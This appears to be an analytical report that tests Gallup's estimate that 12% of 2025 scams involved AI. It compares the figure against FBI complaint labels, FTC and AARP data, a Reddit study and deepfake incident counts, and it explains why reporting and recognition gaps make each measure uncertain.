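A call to the bar association would reveal that the card was forged, but not whether the scammer made it with AI or ordinary image software. Better translation can even remove the clumsy English that people have long learned to treat as a warning sign of a scam. The most common uses, according to insiders and OpenAI, are mainly translation and writing, which victims are least able to recognize. So if AI use in scams grew mostly through translation and writing, the self-reported share of scams involving AI could stay almost flat while the true share rose a lot.

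### Whether this puts the true share above 12%

Written messages were the main channel in just over half of the scams described to Gallup. If we round that to half and assume scammers used AI in none of the others, the true share of scams involving AI in the broad sense would exceed 12% if scammers used it in at least about a quarter of the written ones. The share would be about 26% at the spam study's rate of 51%, but only 7% at the BEC rate of 14%.

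The higher rate seems closer to the truth for 2025 as a whole, because both rates are minimum estimates for April, AI use was still increasing, and scammers could use AI at any point in a long exchange, not only in the first email. Phone scammers can also read from AI-written scripts, and fake shops can use AI for their websites and product pictures, so the share outside written scams is surely above zero. Investment scams alone, which made up 19% of the scams in the survey, could account for much of the 12%. If operations like those in the interviews ran just under two-thirds of them, that would be enough to bring the true share to 12%.

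But we don't know who ran the scams in Gallup's sample. Victims of romance-baiting often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the median loss in the survey was $500, so most of the survey's scams were probably of other kinds. A local scammer who takes a deposit for an apartment they don't own may write three short messages and have no use for AI. These sources make a broad-sense share above 12% likely, but they can't provide a number, because none of them examined a representative sample of scams that cost Americans money.

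The evidence on deepfakes alone is too thin to show whether their true share is above or below 12%. Cidon told Columbia Magazine in February 2026 that reports of criminals using deepfakes were "mostly anecdotal" and that large technology companies and their customers hold most of the relevant data. He expects criminals to use deepfakes first in expensive attacks on companies, where a larger payoff justifies the effort. The political ads on Meta are a counterexample, since they reached ordinary consumers for only a few thousand dollars each.

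## How the figure compares with FBI complaint counts and other surveys

In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where people and companies report online crime, began counting complaints that mention AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 such complaints out of 1,008,597, or 2.2%. The people who filed them reported losing $893 million, which is 4.3% of the $20.9 billion lost across all complaints. Both shares are far below Gallup's 12%. IC3 covers a different set of crimes and counts AI in a different way, so its lower shares don't show that Gallup's respondents overstated AI use.

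### How a complaint gets the AI label

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The trade publication PPC Land explains that analysts applied the label only when the person filing had mentioned AI directly. The label is for tracking and doesn't mean an investigator confirmed anything.

Read literally, this definition covers a woman who suspects that a scammer cloned her son's voice and a man who put his savings into a nonexistent "AI trading bot". It also covers someone who mentions asking ChatGPT whether a company was genuine, although the FBI intends such labels to describe the tool used to commit the crime. It leaves out a victim who read AI-translated love letters without ever suspecting that AI was involved. The FBI doesn't explain how analysts look for references to AI, so it's unclear whether someone who writes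 only that the caller "sounded like a recording" would get the label.

PPC Land concludes that the count of 22,364 complaints almost certainly understates AI's role in fraud. That is probably right for AI involvement in the broad sense, but the count isn't a strict minimum, because some of the complaints may describe crimes in which nobody used AI. The $893 million is more accurately described as money lost by people whose complaints mentioned AI, though headlines from The Independent and Malwarebytes presented it as money Americans lost to AI scams.

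### Which complaints mention AI

The FBI gives separate AI figures for 26 types of crime. This table shows seven of them, with shares calculated from the FBI's totals for each type.

| Crime type | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of that type's complaints | Losses in AI complaints | Share of that type's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
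| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Tech support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI losses and most of the difference in average loss between complaints that mention AI (about $39,900) and all complaints ($20,700). Among complaints with a listed crime type other than investment, those mentioning AI averaged $18,200, slightly more than the $16,700 average for all such complaints. So the FBI's figures give little reason to think that AI makes a given type of scam much more expensive for the victim.

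The AI figures for some of the smaller categories are based on very few cases. Only 63 complaints about counterfeit goods and copyright mentioned AI, but they account for 38% of that category's losses, presumably because one or two of the claims were very large.

The 26 rows add up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which leaves 8,868 complaints and $95 million of the FBI's totals without a crime type. The FBI's table for all complaints also falls short, by about 240,000, so analysts may not have assigned a type to every complaint. That doesn't quite fit the FBI's statement that the AI label becomes available only after someone has selected a crime type. The report also gives two numbers for complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency, 7,623 in one table and 8,712 in another. These discrepancies are too small to affect the comparison with Gallup, but the breakdown by crime type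 is less exact than it looks.

Complainants aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.7% for those aged 17 and younger. The types of crime differ a lot between these groups, so this is only weak evidence about who notices AI. But the older complainants who mentioned it reported losing $352 million, or about $112,000 each, which is 39% of all the AI losses.

### Fake AI trading products

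The FBI says investment scammers use AI to generate large numbers of different conversations with potential victims and to make fake videos of celebrities and executives. It doesn't discuss scams in which AI is only the sales pitch, although its definition would include them. Winters distinguishes these sales pitches from deepfakes of "experts" who recommend an investment. The pitches usually promise huge profits from automated cryptocurrency trading.

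Nobody has published the number of IC3 complaints in each group. The false sales pitch is common enough that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has taken several companies to court over it. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to a congressional committee, describes cases against businesses that exaggerated what their AI could do or how much money customers could make with it. At least 74% of the losses in complaints that mention AI also involve cryptocurrency. This fits the trading-bot pitch, but victims of other investment scams usually pay in cryptocurrency too.

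Excluding investment complaints that were only about an imaginary AI product would affect the dollar figure much more than the number of complaints. If half of the investment complaints that mention AI were of this kind, removing them would lower AI's share of all complaints from 2.2% to 2.0% and AI-related losses from $893 million to about $577 million. Removing all investment complaints that mention AI would leave $261 million, or 1.3% of the losses reported to IC3.

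Many cases probably belong in both groups. Winters describes a 2023 campaign in which deepfake videos of Elon Musk promoted a fake trading platform called "Quantum AI". A Texas retiree who lost $10,000 to it could have mentioned AI because of the product's name without realizing the video was fake. The AI label would then be correct by accident, like the lucky guesses in Gallup's survey.

### Why the FBI's share is lower than Gallup's

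Part of the difference comes from the crimes people report to IC3. Extortion and harassment make up 19% of the AI complaints with a listed crime type, and neither is usually a scam in Gallup's sense, because the victim is threatened rather than deceived. IC3 also takes complaints from companies. For example, the FBI's explanation of AI in employment fraud is mostly about applicants who fake their voices in online interviews to get into an employer's network.

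This can't explain most of the gap, though. Investment fraud has the highest AI share of any crime type, at 6.0%, so no mix of the listed types could produce 12%. Investment opportunities featured in 19% of the scams in Gallup's survey, while investment fraud makes up 9.5% of the IC3 complaints with a listed type. Raising investment fraud's share to 19% would increase the share of these complaints that mention AI from about 1.8% to 2.2%.

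How people come to mention AI probably matters more. Gallup asked respondents about AI directly. People filing a complaint have to think of AI themselves and consider it worth writing down, when they mainly want their money back and the FBI mainly wants to know where it went. If IC3's complainants suspected AI as often as Gallup's respondents did, fewer than one in five who suspected it mentioned it. That seems plausible, because mentioning AI does little to help recover the money.

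But a prompt can lead people to suspect AI that wasn't there, as well as remind them of AI they had noticed, so the gap between 2.2% and 12% could consist of correct answers, false alarms or both. The FBI's low share is therefore not evidence that Gallup's figure is too high, but the gap doesn't measure how much AI the complainants missed either.

Business email compromise allows a more direct comparison, because researchers have examined the emails themselves. The study by Columbia, the University of Chicago and Barracuda estimated that AI wrote at least 14% of these emails in April 2025, but only 0.5% of complaints about this crime mention AI. The two figures cover different sets of emails, since most fraudulent emails fail and nobody reports them to IC3. But even if AI-written emails were only a quarter as likely to succeed as the rest, they would make up about 4% of the successful ones,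 roughly seven times the share of complaints that mention AI. So when AI wrote the email, complainants must usually have failed to notice or mention it.

The FBI makes a similar argument about investment fraud, but with weaker evidence. It notes that complaints mentioning AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses, and concludes that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved in scams". The conclusion is probably true, since people who worked in scam compounds described using ChatGPT daily. But it doesn't follow from the two dollar figures, which would be the same if scammers had used no AI in the other cases.

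### Scams nobody reports and AI nobody notices

The FBI's count can miss an AI scam because the victim never filed a complaint (the reporting gap) or filed one without realizing that AI was involved (the recognition gap). Gallup largely avoided the reporting gap by asking a random sample of adults about scams, including unreported ones, but its survey doesn't reduce the recognition gap.

Gallup also found that in 79% of the scams, the victim told at least one organization, but usually one that doesn't pass reports on to federal agencies.

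| Where the victim reported the scam | Share of scams |
|---|---|
| Bank or other financial institution | 55% |
| Payment app | 25% |
| State or local police | 18% |
| FTC | 10% |
| Federal law enforcement, including IC3 | 7% |
| FTC or federal law enforcement | 13% |

Suppose scammers used AI in 1,000 scams and the victims recognized it in 250 of them. If 7% of those victims complained to federal law enforcement, fewer than 20 of the 1,000 scams could appear in the FBI's AI count, even if every complainant mentioned AI. Multiplying the count by 14 to allow for unreported scams would raise it to about 250. The other 750 would still be missing, because the correction adds only unreported scams in which the victim noticed the AI.

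The reporting gap lowers the number of AI complaints, but it lowers their share of all complaints only if victims report AI scams less often than other scams. In Gallup's survey, victims reported 3% of scams under $125 to the FTC or federal law enforcement, 11% of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those costing $2,000 or more. If AI scams tend to be expensive, they should therefore be overrepresented in complaints. For example, if 12% of scams involved AI, and victims reported 20% of those and 11% of the rest, AI scams would make up about 20% of complaints. Underreporting alone is thus a poor explanation for the FBI's low share.

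These rates are approximate because only 59 people in the survey described a scam that the victim had reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement, so each loss group is small. Gallup also doesn't publish reporting rates for scams that included AI. The most common reasons for not reporting were that reporting wouldn't get the money back (75%), that it wouldn't stop future scams (64%) and that the victim didn't know where to go (58%). None of these is obviously connected to AI, so there is no strong reason to expect a different reporting rate for AI scams with the same loss.

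### The $6.3 billion estimate

*The Scam Economy* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) gives the most prominent estimate of what AI-enabled fraud cost Americans in 2025, $6.3 billion. The Federation multiplied the FBI's $893 million by 7.1 because about 14% of victims in the Justice Department's 2017 fraud survey reported the fraud to law enforcement (1 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 7.1).

Other reporting rates give very different results. The last column here divides $893 million by each rate.

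| Reporting rate | What the rate measures | Implied losses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Scams of $2,000 or more reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement (Gallup) | $4.5 billion |
| 14% | Fraud victims who told law enforcement in 2017 (Consumer Federation of America) | $6.3 billion |
| 7% | Scams reported to federal law enforcement (Gallup) | $12.8 billion |
| 4.8% | Victims of mass-market fraud who complained to a government body or Better Business Bureau (FTC) | $18.6 billion |

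The 14% includes reports to local police, so the share of victims who complain to IC3 is presumably lower, which would make the multiplier of 7.1 too small. But the 14% is a share of victims, not of dollars. People report large losses more often, so complaints cover a larger share of the money than of the scams, which would make the multiplier too big. The Federation calls its multiplier conservative because some studies have found reporting rates of 4% to 5%, but those are also shares of victims, so they have the same problem.

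The FTC faced the same difficulty when it estimated what fraud costs people aged 60 and over. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) reports that older adults told the agency they lost about $3 billion in 2025. The agency estimated the real total at between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion, or 4.5 to 40 times the reported amount. It explained that underreporting, "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood". This uncertainty is especially serious for the AI figure, since most of the money comes from a few thousand investment complaints that average $145,000 each.

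Even a perfect multiplier would correct only for the reporting gap. It would give the total losses of everyone who would mention AI in a complaint. That includes people who bought AI trading bots that didn't exist, and leaves out victims who didn't notice the AI used on them. If victims recognized AI in only a quarter of the scams that used it, and never reported it where there was none, the true figure could be several times larger than $6.3 billion, but it could be smaller if most of the investment complaints involved AI only as a sales pitch. The estimate is best read as an illustration of how much the FBI's figure might grow with better reporting.

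The $6.3 billion is also part of the Federation's $148.2 billion estimate for all online scams and crimes, because the FBI's AI complaints are already in its total. The Federation's press release obscures this by saying that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion".

### Where the $7.9 billion came from

In September 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT put a larger figure, $7.9 billion, in a headline about AI fraud. But the article itself, *ИИ-мошенничество стало более убедительным и эффективным* ("AI fraud has become more convincing and effective") (Darth Sahara, 2026), explains that the figure covers investment scams, of which AI fraud is a part.

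The number matches the FTC's March 2026 testimony that consumers reported losing more than $7.9 billion to investment scams of every kind in 2025. The FTC doesn't publish a breakdown of that total by use of AI or deepfakes, so it doesn't show how much was lost to AI scams. If complaints mentioning AI made up the same share of losses as in the FBI's investment category, they would account for about $580 million.

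AARP, an advocacy organization for older Americans, correctly lists losses of $7.9 billion to investment scams and $893 million to AI-related ones. Adding the two figures would be wrong because the same loss can be in both. The FTC's database, Consumer Sentinel, takes in reports from nearly 180 sources, including the FBI's IC3.

### What other surveys asked

Other surveys could in principle provide a better check on the 12% than complaints do, but they often measure something else. Winters cites an April 2026 AARP survey in which 38% of American adults had lost money to a scam or had sensitive information used fraudulently. Only 24% in Gallup's survey had ever been scammed as adults, probably in part because Gallup mostly excluded the misuse of personal information. Winters also cites National Council on Aging surveys in which 77% of respondents had seen at least one scam on social media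 in the past year. The Council's research also found worry about voice cloning, but neither organization's figure is the share of scams that used AI.

The U.S. News poll's question about AI was whether it made scams harder to identify. People can answer that from news stories without ever having lost money.

| Source | Who answered or complained | Attempts or losses | Who ran or paid for it | What it measures about AI |
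|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Random sample of US adults | Losses in the household in 2025 | Gallup ran it, 12 companies and nonprofits paid | Whether the costliest scam included AI or a deepfake |
| AARP survey | US adults | Losses and misused information | AARP | No AI share in the cited result |
| National Council on Aging surveys | Mainly older adults | Attempts seen on social media | National Council on Aging | Worry about voice cloning |
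| U.S. News poll | Americans | Attempts | U.S. News | Belief that AI makes scams harder to identify |
| FBI | People and companies who filed complaints | Both | US government | Whether the complaint mentions AI |

A survey could accurately report that nearly everyone had encountered a deepfake scam, even if deepfakes featured in only 1% of attempts and perhaps in hardly any of the scams that cost people money. In Gallup's survey, 41% of adults said that someone tried to scam them at least once a day. If one attempt in 100 contained a deepfake, a person who got one attempt a day would have a 97% chance of encountering at least one deepfake over a year.

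Surveys that ask about attempted scams also count people who recognized a fake and ignored it, whereas Gallup asked only about scams that succeeded. These people should be better at identifying AI, but the deepfakes they describe are the ones that failed. The figure from such a survey therefore wouldn't show whether Gallup's 12% is too low or too high.

Complaints to consumer groups have the same limitations as complaints to the FBI, and there are far fewer of them. The headline of the National Consumers League's *Top Ten Scams Report* refers to a surge in AI-powered fraud in 2025, but the report analyzes only 1,376 complaints to the League's website, Fraud.org. The League cautions that these complaints are self-reported and aren't representative of fraud victims nationally.

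## The rise in complaints mentioning AI or deepfakes through September 2025

Reports of scams involving AI rose steeply between 2023 and 2025. Scammers may have been using more AI, but victims may also have become more likely to mention it. These explanations have different implications for Gallup's 12% figure.

The count that runs through September 2025 is from Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection, and it covers incidents in public sources rather than complaints. The main sets of complaint records end in other months, or their publishers don't give the end month, so each set needs its own dates.

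### Reports to AARP and the Better Business Bureau

The largest increase was in scams that victims identified as AI-enabled, for example because of a realistic voice or video. These increased 20-fold from 2023 to 2025, according to AARP's *AI Scams Are on the Rise. Detecting Them Is Next to Impossible* (2026). The figure comes from a study that Microsoft's AI for Good Lab published in December 2025. The study covered 531,000 fraud reports from AARP's Fraud Watch Network Helpline and Scam Tracker, the Better Business Bureau's website for reporting scams.

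AARP doesn't say how many of these reports there were in either year, in which month the data end, or whether the reports' number or share rose 20-fold. If it was the number, part of the increase could reflect more people reporting scams. But a study published in December 2025 can't cover all of that year, so comparing raw numbers would understate the annual increase.

A 20-fold rise is compatible with very different levels of AI use. Half of the scams reported to AARP's helpline in 2025 were impostor scams, including 20,400 in which the scammer posed as a business or government agency and 700 in which they posed as a relative. The helpline therefore received at least 42,000 reports. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) collected 102,054 Scam Tracker reports from February 2024 to October 2025, or about 58,000 a year. The two sources together come to roughly 100,000 reports a year. A 20-fold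 rise would be an increase from 600 reports to 12,000 if 12% of them mentioned AI in 2025, but from 50 to 1,000 if only 1% did.

The best-known use of voice cloning is impersonating a relative on the phone, but the helpline's 700 reports of family impersonation were less than 2% of its total. Even if all of those scams used a cloned voice, they would add little to a figure like Gallup's.

The case of Sharon Brightwell, a retired music teacher in Florida, shows how a victim may come to identify AI. In July 2025 she gave a courier $15,000 in cash after hearing what sounded like her daughter sobbing on the phone about a car accident. Her grandson later checked a location app and found that his mother was at work. Brightwell believes the scammers cloned her daughter's voice from a Facebook post, and she told AARP, "That was her voice." She may well be right, but the evidence AARP gives is her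 recognition of the voice. Someone who got the same call in 2015 would probably have thought the caller was a good actor or that panic had misled them.

### Federal complaint records

The FBI counted 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025. This figure can't be compared with earlier years because no previous FBI annual report had a section on AI, according to the National Council on Aging's *What Are AI Scams?*

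ConsumerAffairs reports that the FBI received more than 9,000 AI-related complaints from January to July 2025, or about 1,300 a month. Subtracting these from the annual total leaves about 13,000 for August to December, or about 2,700 a month. By this rough comparison, the monthly rate would have doubled within the year.

But this calculation works only if the FBI labeled complaints the same way for both counts. Analysts may have added the label to many earlier complaints after releasing the first figure. If the final count for January to July was about 13,000, the monthly rate didn't rise.

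The FTC doesn't publish a count of reports that mention AI or deepfakes. It says its Consumer Sentinel database holds 30 million fraud reports from 2020 to 2025, so a search of their text could produce a much longer series than the FBI's. However, the organizations that supply the reports keep changing. FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025) announced five new contributors that autumn, including the retailer Lowe's, the neighborhood app Nextdoor and the sheriff's department in King County, Washington. The new contributors mostly supply reports of business and government impostor scams. If people mention AI more often in such reports, adding these contributors could raise the share of reports that mention AI even if scammers and victims behaved as before. A fair comparison over time would have to use only reports from organizations that contributed throughout.

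### Scam posts on Reddit

*Understanding Scam Trends and Rail Paths from Reddit Self-Disclosure Narratives* (Zhang, Bottarelli and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 124,397 posts from 2023 to 2025 in three Reddit forums about scams. Each post had a tag or another user's comment identifying it as describing a real scam. The paper reports that the share related to AI rose from 7.8% in 2023 to 13.3% in 2024 and 29.7% in 2025. Among 21,304 posts whose scam type the researchers could identify, the shares were 9.9%, 22.5% and 44.1%.

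These percentages are almost certainly ten times too high. The paper also reports 548 AI-related posts in the smaller set, or 2.57%, which can't be the average of three yearly shares that all exceed 9%. If the yearly figures are posts per 1,000, they correspond to about 54, 214 and 280 posts, which add up to 548. The larger set probably contains the same mistake, in which case its AI share rose from 0.8% to 3.0%.

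The mistake doesn't affect the growth rate, which is nearly fourfold either way, but it greatly changes any comparison with Gallup. A share of 29.7% would suggest that the survey missed most AI scams, whereas 3.0% is well below Gallup's 12% and close to the FBI's 2.2%. The Reddit and FBI shares may be similar because people who post on Reddit or complain to the FBI have to bring up AI themselves.

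The researchers labeled payment methods, platforms and other features of the posts by searching for keywords. They also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label 1,800 posts in more detail, and its choice of scam type agreed with human annotators on 88% of 120 test posts. They don't explain how they identified AI-related posts, but they probably used keywords, since they counted these posts across all 124,397 in the dataset.

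Keyword rules treat every year alike, but a simple search for "AI" or "ChatGPT" would also find posts by people who only asked a chatbot for advice. As more people do this, the search will count more posts as AI-related even if scammers don't change anything.

Reddit users aren't typical victims either. One of the forums is called "isthisascam", so some people presumably post before losing any money. Others may live outside the United States. Zhang and colleagues compared the scam types on Reddit with those in a 2025 survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an international anti-fraud organization. Shopping and impersonation scams were more common on Reddit, by 10 and 9.4 percentage points respectively, while fake invoices were 9.6 points less common.

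These differences affect the level of the AI share more than its trend. Investment scams made up 37% of the AI-related posts but only 20% of all posts in the smaller set, so a shift toward investment scams would raise the AI share. But the main scam types' shares changed by only a few percentage points from 2023 to 2025, far too little to explain a fourfold rise.

### Counts of deepfake incidents

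Resemble AI's *Q2 Deepfake Detection Report* (2025) counted 345 deepfake incidents in the first quarter of 2025 and 487 in the second. Resemble AI's *Q3 2025 Deepfake Report* (2025) counted 2,031 for July to September, more than four times the second-quarter total.

The company's later figures cast doubt on this jump. Resemble AI's *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026) lists 1,567 unique incidents for all of 2025, fewer than the earlier report gave for the third quarter alone. The company found them in 3,253 news stories, according to *Deepfakes Were an Enterprise Tech Problem; Now They Are Everyone's Problem*, an article carried by the radio station KBEW 98 Country. The quarterly reports may have counted several stories about the same event separately, although the company also described the third-quarter incidents as "unique". Until the company publishes all four quarters with duplicates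 removed, its figures can't be used to measure how much incidents increased.

Most of the 2,031 incidents weren't scams. The company classified 774 as financial fraud, and 385 involved reported financial losses. Its list of major incidents worldwide includes a police department's use of ChatGPT to edit a photo of drug evidence, and an AI image of a flooded television studio used to warn about scams that involve fake storm damage.

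One case that does fit Gallup's definition of a scam is that of an Ohio man who sent $70 in gift cards after watching a deepfake video in which the singer Jelly Roll appeared to tell him he had won a car. The fake was discovered because a driver's license in the video misspelled the name as "Jolly Roll". Without that error, the case might never have reached the news.

Public databases have similar problems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news stories about harm from AI. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched this monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. Matching entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for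 2025.

The same monitor can also record a general article about a trend as another incident. For example, OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) is an entry for an article about deepfakes growing by nearly 900%. A researcher who counted entries without reading them would count this one as further evidence of growth.

### Three explanations for the rise

**Scammers used more AI.** This is very likely part of the explanation, because evidence that doesn't depend on victims' reports also suggests it. AI-written spam increased steadily after ChatGPT's release, and workers in scam compounds described using it every day. Pindrop's Vijay Balasubramaniyan told AARP that his team had listened in on a West African scam call center for years. In 2024 the team stopped hearing 12 familiar employees and heard AI-generated voices instead. His account describes AI directly replacing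 people, though it covers only one call center and Pindrop sells protection against such voices.

Growth in scammers' use of AI, broadly defined, probably can't explain all of a 20-fold rise. If scammers had used AI in 5% of scams in 2023, a 20-fold increase in that share would mean they used it in every scam in 2025. Deepfakes could have increased that much if they were very rare in 2023.

**Victims became more aware of AI.** Nearly nine in ten older adults in a recent AARP poll were worried about AI-enabled scams, and that worry could make victims quicker to mention AI when they report a loss. Lisa Reppell, a coauthor of the Microsoft study, told AARP that the increase lines up with the arrival of AI. Public awareness of AI also grew during those years, so the timing supports both explanations.

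**Organizations changed how they collect or label reports.** The FBI's AI label is one example, since a count can go from zero to thousands when an agency starts keeping it. The trained fraud specialists on AARP's helpline may also have started asking about AI or suggesting that a voice was cloned. AARP's article doesn't mention any change in how the helpline or Scam Tracker collects reports, but doesn't rule one out.

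Mentions of AI can double even if scammers' use of it stays constant. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 complaints in each of two years, and scammers used AI in 3,000 of the cases each year. In the second year, victims are twice as likely to mention AI, whether or not the scammers used it.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Scams that used AI | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Victims who recognize the AI and mention it | 150 (5%) | 300 (10%) |
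| Scams that didn't use AI | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Victims who mention AI by mistake | 35 (0.5%) | 70 (1%) |
| Complaints mentioning AI | 185 | 370 |

The explanations can also reinforce each other. If AI use in scams rose fourfold and victims of AI scams became five times as likely to recognize and mention it, correct reports would rise 20-fold, far more than either change would cause alone.

Researchers with access to the complaints could partly separate the explanations by counting descriptions of what victims heard, whether or not they mention AI. If scammers cloned more voices, more people should write that the caller sounded exactly like their son. If victims only became more aware of AI, the number of these descriptions should stay about the same, but more of the people who give them should blame AI. The test is imperfect because people who have heard about voice cloning may remember a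 closer resemblance than there was.

### When incomplete records can show a trend

Mengesha and colleagues developed their framework for cases like this, where nobody has complete records. They point out that a raw count of AI incidents depends on how widely AI is used, how often its use causes harm, and how readily people notice and report that harm. Before an incident enters a database, someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI played a part, keep a record and report it. The report then has to be collected and judged relevant.

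Incomplete records can still show a trend if they miss about the same proportion of cases each year. For example, complaints to the FBI about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose from about 42,000 in 2024 to 62,000 in 2025. To allow for unreported cases, Mengesha and colleagues multiply both numbers by about 20, based on the FTC's reporting rate of 4.8%, which gives roughly 850,000 and 1.24 million victims. These totals are very uncertain, but the growth is about 1.5-fold with or without the correction, provided that the reporting rate didn't change.

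That condition is much harder to meet for complaints that mention AI. The chance that a victim recognizes AI depends on how good the fakes are and how much the victim has heard about them, and both were changing quickly. Collecting more complaints wouldn't solve this, because a larger sample would have the same problem.

The framework also compares harm with exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm to occur. If losses double while the number of deepfake ads quadruples, each ad does less harm on average, even though total harm has grown. Mengesha and colleagues tried to make this comparison for deepfake investment scams in the United States in 2024 and 2025, but called the trend "unclassifiable". They thought harm and exposure had probably both increased, but couldn't tell reliably which had grown faster.

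Their search of another public collection, the AI Incident Database, found 13 matching entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025. Some entries cover many victims, so estimates of the total ranged from 13 to 1,101 for 2024 and from 23 to 970,166 for 2025. The number of people harmed could have barely changed or risen several hundredfold.

Mengesha and colleagues still think it more likely than not that exposure grew faster than harm, which would suggest that people were getting better at avoiding these scams. This guess deserves little weight because it relies on cybersecurity companies' growth figures for deepfakes in general, which the researchers themselves say are not directly relevant to US investment scams.

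### What a rise means for Gallup's 12%

A rise in recognized AI scams doesn't show how many went unrecognized. Suppose scammers used AI in 1,000 scams one year, and victims recognized it in 300 of them and in 600 the next year. Unrecognized cases would have fallen from 700 to 400 if scammers again used AI in 1,000 scams, but risen to 2,400 if they used it in 3,000. Victims' reports would double either way. If fakes improved fast enough, reports could even fall while AI use grew.

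Gallup's 12% figure covers the whole of 2025, so if AI use increased during the year, the true share was higher in December than the annual average. For the same reason, estimates of AI use from 2023 or 2024 are probably too low for the scams in the survey.

Growing awareness of AI is less of a problem within Gallup's survey than in complaint records. Someone who complained to the FBI in January 2025 knew only what people knew about AI at the time. Gallup's respondents all answered in January or February 2026, so they judged scams from early and late 2025 with the same knowledge. But if Gallup repeats the survey and the figure rises to 18%, it will be as hard as it is with complaints to tell whether scammers used more AI or respondents became more suspicious.

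The rise also doesn't show whether false alarms were rare enough for the 12% to be an undercount. If the rise came mostly from scammers using more AI, the number of unrecognized cases could have grown too. If it came mostly from greater awareness, victims probably recognized more of the AI used on them by the time Gallup asked, and also blamed AI by mistake more often. Both changes would make the 12% less likely to be too low.
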